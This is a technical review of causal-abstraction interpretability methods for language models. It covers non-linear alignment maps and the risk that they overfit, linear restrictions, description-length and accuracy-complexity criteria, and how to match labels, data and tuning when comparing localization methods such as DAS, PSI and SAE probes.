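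The same step works for every other swap. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so each activation that produces "are" is surrounded by uncountably many others that do too. There are only countably many swaps, so each can have its own activation and φ stays invertible. The construction doesn't use how the network represents number, so it could equally have made the swap produce "is" or "dog".

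The fifth assumption is needed only for runs without a swap. In those runs φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the map cannot correct a wrong answer. IIA counts only runs with a swap, so it can be high even for a network that fails the task.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The map is a lookup table built with perfect knowledge of the network and every input, and the paper compares it to extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent can find such a map from a limited number of examples and whether the map would work on new inputs.

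### Small networks with known algorithms

The first experiments repeat the hierarchical equality task from the original DAS work, in which a network with three layers of 16 neurons decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The researchers tested three algorithms. The first stores whether each pair is equal, the second stores only whether the left pair is equal, and the third stores the identity of the first object.

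With rotations, IIA for the first two algorithms was high in the early layers and much lower in the third. A researcher would normally conclude that the equality variables are in the early layers. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated which layer held the variables. The most flexible maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

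IIA for the third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Even on the training data, the RevNet never exceeded 55% with 1.28 million examples. With only 1,000 examples, its training IIA exceeded 99%, so a RevNet of this size can apparently memorise a thousand swaps but not a million. One reason may be that the trained network places inputs with the same two equality values close together. In the third layer, the closest such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values. This makes the individual objects hard for a map to tell apart, although the information is still there. The result also shows that a flexible map of realistic size cannot fit everything, so we can still learn something about the network from its failures.

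A second task gives a better test because the researchers controlled which algorithm the network used. The network receives six objects and computes

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm follows the formula, computing the two "and" conditions and then combining them. Another checks whether x₃ = x₄ and, separately, whether at least one of the other pairs matches. Both always give the right answer. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same with the second algorithm's variables. They then froze each network and tested both algorithms on it.

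With rotations, each network had a perfect IIA for its own algorithm, but IIA for the other algorithm was only about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With RevNets, the two algorithms had almost the same IIA in the first network, and both had a perfect IIA in the second. With such a flexible map, IIA therefore could not distinguish a network's known algorithm from the other one. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether rotations work for ordinary networks, because training had placed the variables in specific neurons, where a rotation could easily isolate them.

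### Indirect object identification in Pythia

The larger experiments use sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised variable is the order of the names. If the second sentence begins with the first name mentioned, the answer is the second name, and vice versa. The swap replaces half of the coordinates at a middle layer, and the score depends only on which of the two names the network ranks higher, so chance is again about 50%.

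The Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million do not. A RevNet nevertheless found an alignment in all four. The alignment was perfect on randomly initialised models of every size. It was less accurate on the two small models after training, perhaps because their activations had come to lie along a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

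Checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model show how the result depends on the map. The model begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during the training of Pythia-410M |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including at random initialisation |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
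| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

The rotation looks like the most trustworthy of these maps because its score rises as the model learns. But its IIA is sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even the rotation may be learning part of the task. The researchers lean towards the linear explanation here but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

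On the two smallest models, the fits converged only with higher numerical precision and a different learning rate. Most of the five versions of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds gave perfect alignments, but the researchers found no perfect alignment for one version that had learned the task. They suspect the problem was in how they trained the map. A non-linear fit can therefore fail because of poor optimisation as well as because of the network.

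### The same test with new names

In these experiments, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports a stricter test on Pythia-410M in an appendix, with entirely different names in the two sets. On the randomly initialised model, even the flexible RevNet map no longer produced an alignment that worked on the test sentences. On the trained model, the RevNet still reached perfect IIA, and the rotation reached a reasonably high IIA.

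A likely explanation is that the map had learned how the random network encodes particular names and what to do with each, which is useless for names that were not in its training data. The trained model probably encodes the order of the names in much the same way whatever the names are.

The main text says that with disjoint names "the learned alignment map fails to generalise", but does not mention that this happened only on the untrained model. Someone who reads only the main text could conclude that non-linear maps always fail on new names. The appendix suggests instead that even a very flexible map can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one if the test requires the map to generalise. The evidence is limited to one task and one layer of one model, and it does not show whether new names would also expose a map that fits the wrong algorithm to a trained network.

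### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which the paper recommends when researchers have reason to believe that their variable has a linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a possible defence of such restrictions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is allowed. The theorem makes implementation trivial for the class of all invertible maps, but not for smaller classes. They don't name one correct class, but they argue that the choice should depend on what we want from computational explanations, and that generalization and prediction are the best guides.

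They also describe a circuit in which even a very simple map seems too permissive. The circuit receives two pairs of symbols. Gate D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses its value. Gate D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and the output copies D₂. The answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does.

Define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair match, so the circuit seems to compute both equalities and compare them. Suppose the first pair differ and the second match. Then D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0, so B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. Setting B₁ to 1 and converting back gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts. But the output changed because the map rewrote D₂, while D₁, the gate that supposedly carries the variable, affects nothing.

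This map is not linear, but there is some evidence that language models rarely require non-linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite linear encodings of variables in arithmetic, sentiment, syntax, factual recall and several other tasks. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. They also point out that all of this work assumed linearity, so it could hardly have found a counterexample. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a non-linear encoding in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol while its magnitude encoded the position. When a symbol occurs twice, the same line stores both occurrences, and no linear subspace can separate them.

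Curved structure alone does not require a non-linear map, because a subspace can contain a whole circle. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* counts as evidence for non-linear encoding. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary linear DAS on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the answer in an eight-dimensional subspace reached an IIA of 100% after layer 18.

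### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

A linear map can still find a variable that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, a follow-up to the theorem with the same lead author, show this with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and then swaps the first. The result is equivalent to

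h_new = h_base + (v·h_source - v·h_base) u, with u·v = 1

One-dimensional DAS is the special case where u and v are the same unit vector. The extra matrix lets the swap read along v and write along a different direction, u.

Suppose the first axis of an activation encodes the subject's gender, with -1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second axis determines the verb, which is plural when the value is positive. "The man" gives (-1, -3) and "the woman" gives (1, -3), so both take a singular verb. A one-dimensional rotation can move the second coordinate by at most 1, which leaves the verb singular. With v = (1, 0.1) and u = (0, 10), swapping from "the woman" into "the man" adds (0, 20), which changes the activation to (-1, 17) and makes the verb plural. The verb's number now seems to depend on the subject's gender, which is not true of any competent model of English.

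Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and

gap / spread > (m + s) / (2d)

Here d is the minimum distance of each class from zero along the first direction, and spread is the largest difference within a class. Along the second direction, s is the value beyond which the output is certain, m is the largest value that occurs, and gap is the smallest distance between any activation and the thresholds s and -s. The swap has to turn a difference of at least 2d into a movement of up to m + s, so it multiplies differences by (m + s)/(2d). It also multiplies the spread within each class by this factor, but the condition keeps these unwanted movements too small to change the output. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, holds for rotations.

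In Pythia-1B, the map made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects across layers. Rotations had some effect but could not do this consistently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map moved the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable from the *MIB* benchmark that rotations had failed to align.

The carry is the more worrying case because researchers could reasonably expect the model to use it. Three results from Sutter and colleagues cast doubt on whether the map found a carry that the model uses. In the two-dimensional space of the fitted map, the direction that separates inputs with and without a carry is perpendicular to the one that changes the answer. For subject-verb agreement, the two directions can line up. Removing the subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average,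 with a variation of 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than this variation, and models can compensate for missing components, so the ablation does not prove that the subspace is unused. More tellingly, Sutter and colleagues could fit maps that made the carry change the sum by amounts other than 10, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

A limit on the size of the map would rule out the amplification in the example above. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of a representation: the linear maps may not lengthen any vector. In the swap formula, neither u nor v could then be longer than 1. Since u·v must equal 1, they would have to be the same unit vector, which reduces the swap to one-dimensional DAS. The limit would still allow everything DAS can already do with a single direction, including the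 sizeable control effects in *CausalGym*.

### Searching only the leading principal components

Another way to restrict a linear map is to search only among the directions along which activations vary most. If the columns of U are the first m principal components, the swap becomes

h_new = h_base + U RᵀR Uᵀ (h_source - h_base)

With 4,096-dimensional activations, m = 100 and a 16-dimensional subspace, the fit has 1,344 degrees of freedom instead of 65,280. The fit also cannot use directions in which normal activations hardly vary.

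Variation is a poor guide to what the network uses. A variable may affect the output strongly while accounting for little of the variation, and a search restricted to the leading components would then miss it. Two unrelated directions may also both lie among the leading components, and the search could still combine them. The number of components is one more setting that researchers can tune on labelled data.

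Feucht and colleagues restricted their probes, but not DAS, to the first five principal components, where they searched for circular arrangements of months, weekdays and hours. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although DAS had already located the answer at layer 18. We cannot tell from the probes alone whether layer 18 had no circle or had one outside the five components. Their interventions support the first explanation. When they copied the shared subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, so it had apparently added 6 and 8 as plain numbers before converting the sum to a month.

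### Description length

Instead of banning flexible maps, we can charge for their flexibility. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* mentions two such proposals from the debate about probes. Voita and Titov (2020) measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the online version of their method, the sender divides the data into blocks and sends the first without any model. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

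L = t₁ log₂ K - sum over later blocks of log₂ p(labels in the block | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and encoding the labels in the first block of 100 takes 100 bits. If a probe learns the rule from this block and then needs 0.1 bits per label, the remaining 900 labels take 90 bits, for a total of 190. If a probe instead predicts at chance until it has been trained on 800 labels, and then needs 0.1 bits per label, the total is 100 + 700 + 20 = 820 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs far more data.

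For an alignment map, the labels would be the outputs that the algorithm predicts, and p would be the network's probability of those outputs after the swap. One observation suggests that code length could expose the fits on untrained networks. On a randomly initialised Pythia-31M, the loss stayed flat between training steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. By then the map had processed about 1.5 million examples (256 per step), or one and a half passes through its training data. A map that learns so late would probably need a long code. However, the researchers describe such jumps as a general feature of their fits, so maps fitted to trained networks might need long codes too.

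Description length also depends on the map's architecture, the optimiser and the block size. A short code shows only that the method learned the task from few examples. Pushing the output towards "dog" for one class and "give" for another may also be quick to learn, so code length needs a control task just as accuracy does.

### Accuracy-complexity curves

The second proposal, *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), avoids choosing a single level of complexity. Applied to alignment maps, it would mean fitting many maps and recording the best score at or below each level of complexity c:

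A(c) = highest IIA of any map φ with complexity(φ) ≤ c

The area under this curve summarises it in one number:

area = ∫ A(c) dc, from 0 to the highest complexity considered

If a simple map can find a variable, the curve rises early and the area under it is large. The results for Pythia-410M give a rough version of such curves. At random initialisation, IIA becomes near-perfect only with many RevNet layers, whereas in the fully trained model a rotation already comes close. The two curves meet at the most flexible map, so comparing the models with that map alone would miss the difference.

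The difficulty is to define complexity. For linear probes, *Pareto Probing* uses the rank of the weight matrix W, or its nuclear norm, which is easier to optimise:

‖W‖* = sum of the singular values of W

This measure does not carry over well to DAS. A projection onto k dimensions has k singular values equal to one and the rest equal to zero, so its nuclear norm is k. Every 16-dimensional subspace would count as equally complex, whether it came from a search with thousands of labelled counterfactuals or from no search. The nuclear norm also gives no common scale for rotations and RevNets. We could count layers or parameters instead, but stretching the scale changes the area and can change which network has the larger area.

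*Pareto Probing* also measures complexity by how well a probe can fit shuffled labels. This measure works for any kind of map, but like control accuracy, it depends on the data and the network as well as the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is still no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Plotting accuracy against complexity for the trained network, an untrained copy and a control task together would at least show at which levels of complexity they differ, without requiring anyone to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

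### Non-linear methods in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

The question became practical when non-linear training methods beat DAS in a public comparison. The BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit methods to the *MIB* benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Hirlimann and colleagues entered two extensions of DAS in the track for causal variables. The "non-linear" method passes the rotated features through a small two-layer neural network, but only during training. The "orthogonal" method applies only tanh, which squeezes each feature into the range from -1 to 1.

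The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers and types of counterfactual, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model and variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama-3.1, country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama-3.1, language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama-3.1, carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |
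| Llama-3.1, answer token | 94 (100) | not submitted | 95 (100) |
| Llama-3.1, position of the answer | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Qwen-2.5, answer token | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Qwen-2.5, position of the answer | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains are large for city attributes, averaging 8 to 12 points, and small or absent elsewhere. The small neural network does little better than tanh alone.

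Arad and colleagues cite the theorem to warn that non-linear methods can find variables that are not in the model, but the theorem probably does not explain these gains. If the small neural network is active only in training, the map that the benchmark tests may be no more expressive than the one in DAS. The same goes for tanh if the inverse map undoes it exactly, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so swapping tanh(z) and converting back gives the same result as swapping z. In either case, the methods would choose from the same subspaces as DAS and do better because they train differently. If the inverse is not exact, the swap also distorts the rest of the activation, and the benchmark would have to measure that effect separately.

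Better training does not show that the subspaces reflect the model, because a method that optimises the output more effectively may also be better at forcing it. Arad and colleagues scored the entries on held-out examples but report no control task or untrained-network baseline for them, and they say more controls are needed to show that the methods isolate concepts in the model instead of learning the variable. On the carry, the orthogonal method did no better than DAS, whereas the maps of Sutter and colleagues could move the carry in the same model by reading along one direction and writing along another. This hints that the tanh method has not gained that particular freedom, but it is not evidence about the city attributes, where the method's lead over DAS was largest.

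## Matching labels, data and tuning between methods

Arad and colleagues compared the shared-task entries with scores that Mueller and colleagues had published with the benchmark. DAS ranks first in most of those published results, often by a wide margin. One of the variables is the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", which offer four lettered colours. For the language model Gemma-2 2B, the IIA in percent was:

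| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 dimensions | 77 | 93 |
| Mask over neurons | 63 | 84 |
| Mask over principal components | 52 | 81 |
| Mask over SAE features | 51 | 65 |
| Full-vector swap | 44 | 77 |

Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS performs best, because no other method they compare uses the hypothesised algorithm to learn its features. But the three masks train on the same labelled counterfactuals as DAS. A mask uses the labels only to choose which existing features to copy, while DAS also uses them to learn the directions themselves. So the 26-point gap between DAS and the SAE mask doesn't measure the value of having labels.

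Some of that gap may come from poor fitting. A mask that selects every SAE feature differs from a full-vector swap only in leaving the base's reconstruction error in place. Yet the SAE mask's best score is 12 points below the full-vector swap's. Either the reconstruction error matters a great deal here, or training did not find a better mask that exists.

The training conditions make this second possibility plausible. Mueller and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every task but one, added no regularisation, and did not search settings exhaustively. On the colour questions, each fit had only about 40 updates, from eight passes over about 300 examples in batches of 64. A learning rate that works well for a rotation may not work well for a mask, although using the same rate for every method is simple.

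The amount of data also affects the ranking. On the colour questions, the mask over principal components was 11 points behind the neuron mask in Gemma and 13 behind in Llama-3.1 8B. On ARC, a set of school science questions with about 20 times as much training data, the principal component mask was 1 point ahead in Gemma and 3 ahead in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suspect that there were too few colour questions to produce good components. The SAEs did not have this problem, because other researchers had already trained them on separate data.

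### The parts of a supervision budget

Two methods given the same number of labels can still differ in how they pair inputs, which outputs they train towards, which inputs they use as sources, how many updates they make, and how much tuning they get.

Even the number of labels is hard to compare between methods. If a researcher labels N prompts and has an algorithm that computes the result of any swap, the labels yield N(N - 1) ordered pairs with target outputs. So 100 labelled prompts give difference-in-means 100 examples and DAS up to 9,900.

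An experiment can also use labels before any fitting begins. On the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues test several token positions, including the letter of the correct answer. Finding that position requires the correct answers, even for a full-vector swap. The benchmark also needs them to filter out examples that the network gets wrong.

Muratore and Mathis varied several parts of the budget separately. Their own localization method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), learns a linear subspace as DAS does but gets its target outputs from the network. For the answer-position task, it works as follows:

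1. The researcher lists the possible answers, which are the four letters in the order in which the prompt gives them, and specifies that a swap should transfer the source's position.
2. The frozen network runs on the source, and its probabilities for the four letters, rescaled to add up to 1, become the target.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace until the base, after the swap, has the same probabilities at the same four positions.

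Suppose the network gives 70% to the second letter and 5% to each of the others. The four letters together have 85%, so the target is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). If the second letter is "C" in the source and "K" in the base, the swap should make the base favour "K". In symbols, PSI minimises

- sum over positions i of target_i × log q_i

where q_i is the base's rescaled probability for position i after the swap. DAS would instead put all the weight on the letter that the algorithm predicts.

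PSI uses some supervision, even though its targets don't require correct answers. In the main experiments, Muratore and Mathis used correct answers to filter the training prompts, as the benchmark does. The list of possible answers is also a form of supervision, because writing 75 and 65 for the carry in 47 + 28 requires knowing what a carry does to the sum.

### PSI and DAS with the same training budget

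Against the published scores, PSI looks like an improvement. Its mean over layers is higher than that of DAS in 7 of 12 comparisons on multiple-choice questions and addition. For answer position on ARC in Llama, its best layer reaches 92%, compared with 84% for DAS. But the two methods had different budgets, as the settings for the colour questions in Gemma show:

| Part of the budget | DAS, as published | PSI |
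|---|---|---|
| Target output | The algorithm's answer | The network's own probabilities |
| Pairing | Fixed by the benchmark | Random, with new pairs in every batch |
| Training inputs | About 300 pairs | 383 prompts, in any combination |
| Updates | About 40 | 768 |
| Tuning | No exhaustive search | Three forms of the loss compared at one site |

Muratore and Mathis then retrained DAS with 768 updates at one site, the last token at layer 17 of Gemma. The three forms of the PSI loss differ in how they treat the total probability of the listed answers. The scores are means over three random seeds, with standard deviations.

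| Method | IIA, percent |
|---|---|
| PSI, total probability ignored | 90.2 ± 0.5 |
| PSI, total probability kept at its original level | 92.0 ± 1.4 |
| PSI, total probability maximised | 89.0 ± 0.0 |
| DAS | 91.7 ± 0.9 |

DAS scores within the range of the PSI variants, so which method leads depends on the form of the loss. The differences are also small for a test with 122 pairs, where one pair can shift the score by about 0.8 points. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the methods perform on par, and attribute PSI's lead over the published scores partly to data and training budget.

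The experiment supports parity at this site, but it is weaker evidence about the larger leads elsewhere, because the published scores for this variable and model were already almost equal. DAS averaged 77 and PSI 76, and at the best layer they scored 93 and 92. Running the same test on ARC in Llama, where PSI led by 8 points, would better show whether a matched budget removes a lead.

The data were not fully matched either. Both methods processed 12,256 training examples, but DAS repeated 251 fixed pairs about 49 times each, while PSI used each of 383 prompts 32 times, with new sources each time. DAS also kept its own optimiser and scored its output over the whole vocabulary.

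Methods with equal averages can make different errors. On pairs in which both the position and the letters change, DAS scored 85.6% and the PSI variant that ignores total probability scored 79.3%. These pairs test most directly whether a method has separated position from letter. The PSI variant scored slightly higher when only the letters changed (91.4% against 89.5%), and both methods scored 100% when only the position changed.

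### Pairs, sources and target outputs

A separate experiment at the same site varied the pairing, the target outputs and the pool of sources. All but one condition used the 108 prompts that serve as bases in the benchmark's pair list.

| Sources | Target output | IIA, percent |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's pairs | The algorithm's answer | 91.40 |
| The same sources, shuffled among the bases | The algorithm's answer | 90.06 |
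| The benchmark's pairs | The network's probabilities | 89.94 |
| The same sources, shuffled among the bases | The network's probabilities | 89.87 |
| Drawn only from the 108 base prompts | The network's probabilities | 84.24 |
| Drawn from all 383 eligible prompts, which also serve as bases | The network's probabilities | 90.84 |

Shuffling the sources lowered the score by 1.34 points when the target was the algorithm's answer and by 0.07 when it was the network's own output. Repeated runs at this site varied by about 0.9 points, so neither drop is clearly more than noise. Restricting the sources to the 108 base prompts lowered the score by 5.63 points, much more than the noise. The careful pairing in a counterfactual dataset seems to matter less here than the range of source inputs the dataset supplies.

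Matching only the number of labelled pairs could therefore leave a comparison several points off if one method draws on a narrower set of sources. It is unknown how far this applies beyond one layer, one variable and one small model. With a different variable, random pairs might rarely change the answer, which would make careful pairing more important.

On *RAVEL*, PSI trailed DAS on all three city attributes in both models tested. The network's own probabilities were unreliable there. For a city's continent, the most probable answer on the list was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. Target outputs from an algorithm help more when the network's own output is this diffuse.

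### Correct answers and the network's answers

Using correct answers as targets can also hinder localization. Suppose the correct answer to the source question is the second option, but the network outputs the third. A swap should then transfer the third position, because that is what the network computed. Training on the correct answer instead optimizes the swap to transfer the second.

Muratore and Mathis tested this on 2,241 ARC training questions, of which Gemma answers 79.7% correctly. They trained 16-dimensional subspaces towards four different targets and tested them on 589 pairs of new questions, including 111 in which Gemma answered the source question wrongly. The two middle columns give the percentage of swaps after which Gemma answered the base question with its own answer to the source question. The last column gives the benchmark's score, which counts correct answers on a separate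 set of pairs that Gemma solves.

| Training target | All pairs | Source answered wrongly | Benchmark's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's full distribution | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.03 |
| Its top answer with its probability, and the rest spread evenly | 95.2 | 84.7 | 69.95 |
| Its top answer only | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.27 |
| The correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.45 |

When the network got the source wrong, training on its full distribution transferred its answer in 85.9% of cases, against 72.1% for training on correct answers. These two targets differ both in whose answer they use and in whether they keep the network's uncertainty. The last two rows give the closest comparison of whose answer is used, since both put all the weight on one option. They differ by only 7.2 points, with standard deviations over seeds of 3.9 and 5.6. Keeping the network's confidence in its top answer seems to account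 for much of the rest of the 13.8-point gap.

Each target also did well on the score that resembles it. Using correct answers as the target gave a higher result on the benchmark's score, but by less than 1.5 points. For localization, the network's own answers are the better standard, because an interchange intervention is meant to test what the network computed. Filtering out questions the network answers wrongly hides the difference, since its top answer is then always correct.

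The type of target made little difference to whether a subspace worked with new answer labels. In the test with lowercase letters and digits described earlier, PSI, DAS and a version of PSI trained only on the network's top answer behaved alike. Copying the whole activation did much worse. With the original letters in the source and digits in the base, it moved the answer to the right position on 7.3% of pairs, compared with roughly half for the learned subspaces. When it failed, the network often produced the source's letter, which the learned subspaces mostly did not transfer.

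Muratore and Mathis also checked whether extra training could explain a gap in a related steering experiment. In that experiment, a small learned function edits the activation within the subspace to produce a requested answer, without a source input. Training the subspace and the function together produced 97.5% of the requested answers in one run. Training the subspace first and then freezing it produced 89.6% after 8 passes through the data, 90.4% after 32 and 90.2% after 64. More training did not close the gap, so unequal training is unlikely to explain it.

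### Equal tuning for SAE and ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made one of the more thorough matched comparisons. They trained probes on SAE features and on ordinary activations, using the same examples from 113 classification datasets for both. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines and the sport an athlete plays. Most experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B.

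The ordinary probes were of five kinds: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and MLPs. Each had ten settings to choose from. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on a few features, which also had ten settings. To choose the features, Kantamneni and colleagues calculated for each feature i

difference_i = |average activation in class 1 - average activation in class 0|

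and kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences. This step uses the class labels. An SAE here had up to about a million features, so with very few labelled examples many irrelevant features could show a large difference by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher who already had the five ordinary methods would gain from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and reported its test score, first choosing among only the ordinary methods and then with SAE probes included. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favoured whichever side had tried more variants.

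Adding a probe to the options can lower the test score under this procedure. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The SAE probe is chosen for its higher validation score, so the reported test score falls from 0.89 to 0.87. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

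Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help most when data were scarce, because a good dictionary should narrow the search. They repeated the comparison with 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples and found no average improvement at any size. SAE probes also did not help on average when one class was much rarer than the other.

The tuning was not perfectly even. The researchers used layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which may have disadvantaged the SAE probes. But they also narrowed down the SAEs by their average scores on the test data, which favours the SAE probes. The result concerns reading a variable from activations, so it does not show which features are best for interventions.

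Tuning could also explain some of the shared-task entrants' improvement over DAS on city attributes. Entrants were able to tune their methods on a validation set, but the DAS scores they are compared with are the original ones from Mueller and colleagues. Retuning DAS with the same effort would show how much of the improvement comes from tuning.

### Giving random controls the same search

A control also needs the same tuning as the method it tests. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a later version of the probe-prompting study mentioned earlier, applied this rule to random features. The study starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how a language model's features influence one another and the output, and then groups the features by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin".

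To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo take a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", weaken the groups that belong to Texas, and strengthen those that belong to another state. The edit succeeds if the continuation names the other state's capital. The three kinds of group (here city, state and capital) give seven combinations to try. If the default strength fails, they try a grid of values from 0.1 to 20 and then up to six more. They keep the best result for each pair of entities.

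The random control uses the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant groups. Three random sets were drawn for each pair and given the same search over strengths, and the best result was again kept. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Question | Groups, all three kinds, default strength | Groups, best result | Random features, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 31.4 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
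| Author of a book | 6.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of a company | 23.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painter | 4.4 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

On the founder questions, random features at the default strength had succeeded in only 0.5% of runs. An untuned control would have made the concept groups look about 80 times as effective as random features, whereas the tuned control reduces the ratio to between 5 and 6. (For state capitals, the paper gives a rate of 4.6% for single random sets before the search. If success meant the same thing in both cases, keeping the best result could not have lowered it to 0.7%.)

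The search was still not quite equal, because the real method chose among seven combinations and the control among three random sets. If each random set had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 7.6% from three sets would imply

1 - (1 - 0.076)^(7/3) ≈ 0.17

from seven. That is still far below 41.7%, so the extra choices probably do not explain the result. They do affect what the headline figures mean. A success rate of 72.8% for state capitals means that some combination and strength worked for that share of pairs, and the selection used the answer that the edit was supposed to produce. The best single combination at the default strength succeeded on 43.6%.

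Birardi and Paulo also describe a control that accidentally received labels. They replaced the concept groups for Dallas with the most influential features in the graph and tested this control with each of the other 49 states as the source. With the top 21, 100 and 200 features, it succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, compared with 82% for the concept groups. But the features had kept their group labels, which the procedure used to try different combinations. Without the labels, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

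Removing the labels also removed the choice among seven combinations, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone. A control with shuffled labels kept that choice and succeeded for none of the 49 states, which suggests that trying several combinations is not enough by itself. However, the shuffled control strengthened only three or four features at a time, compared with about 97 for the concept groups.

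### Plotting the score against the number of labels

A comparison at one budget can depend heavily on the budget. Plotting the score against the number of labels avoids having to choose one. For localization methods, the procedure would be:

1. Set aside a test set and choose a range of label counts, such as 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024.
2. For each count n, draw n labelled inputs at random and give every method the same ones.
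3. Within those n, carry out every step that uses labels, including fitting, selecting features, choosing the layer and token, and tuning.
4. Score the result on the test set.
5. Repeat with new draws, and plot the average score and its spread against n on a logarithmic scale.

It is easy to leave tuning labels out of a method's label count. A method that trains on 16 labels and uses 500 more to choose its layer belongs at 516 labels on the plot. A note next to the plot should give how many ordered pairs each method forms from the n inputs and how many updates it makes.

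The vertical gap between the curves at a fixed n shows which method scores higher with the same labels, and the horizontal gap at a fixed score shows how many more labels one method needs. If one method reaches 80% with 50 labels and another with 400, the second needs eight times as many. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on how many labels the researcher has.

Such curves could show whether unsupervised features make localization easier. If an SAE has already isolated the variable, a mask over its features should do well with very few labels, and DAS should catch up as labels are added. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the equivalent test for probes, using scarce data, and found no such advantage on average. For interventions, the colour questions and ARC give only two rough points per method, and the tasks differ in more than size.

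### Arguments against matching

Matching is not always the right goal. A researcher with a thousand labels wants to know which method uses them best, and the ability to learn from target outputs is a real advantage. Without those outputs, DAS would have nothing to optimise. Some methods' data budgets also cannot be equated, since an SAE may need a large body of unlabelled text that DAS does not.

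Some labels are also harder to produce than others. For two-digit addition, a short program can produce any number of labelled counterfactuals, so there is little reason to reward a method for needing fewer. For science questions, no short program gives the correct answers, so a method that needs no labels can be applied to more tasks. Mueller and colleagues use DAS as a ceiling for unsupervised features. This unmatched comparison is sensible as long as nobody takes the gap between the two as evidence about the features alone.

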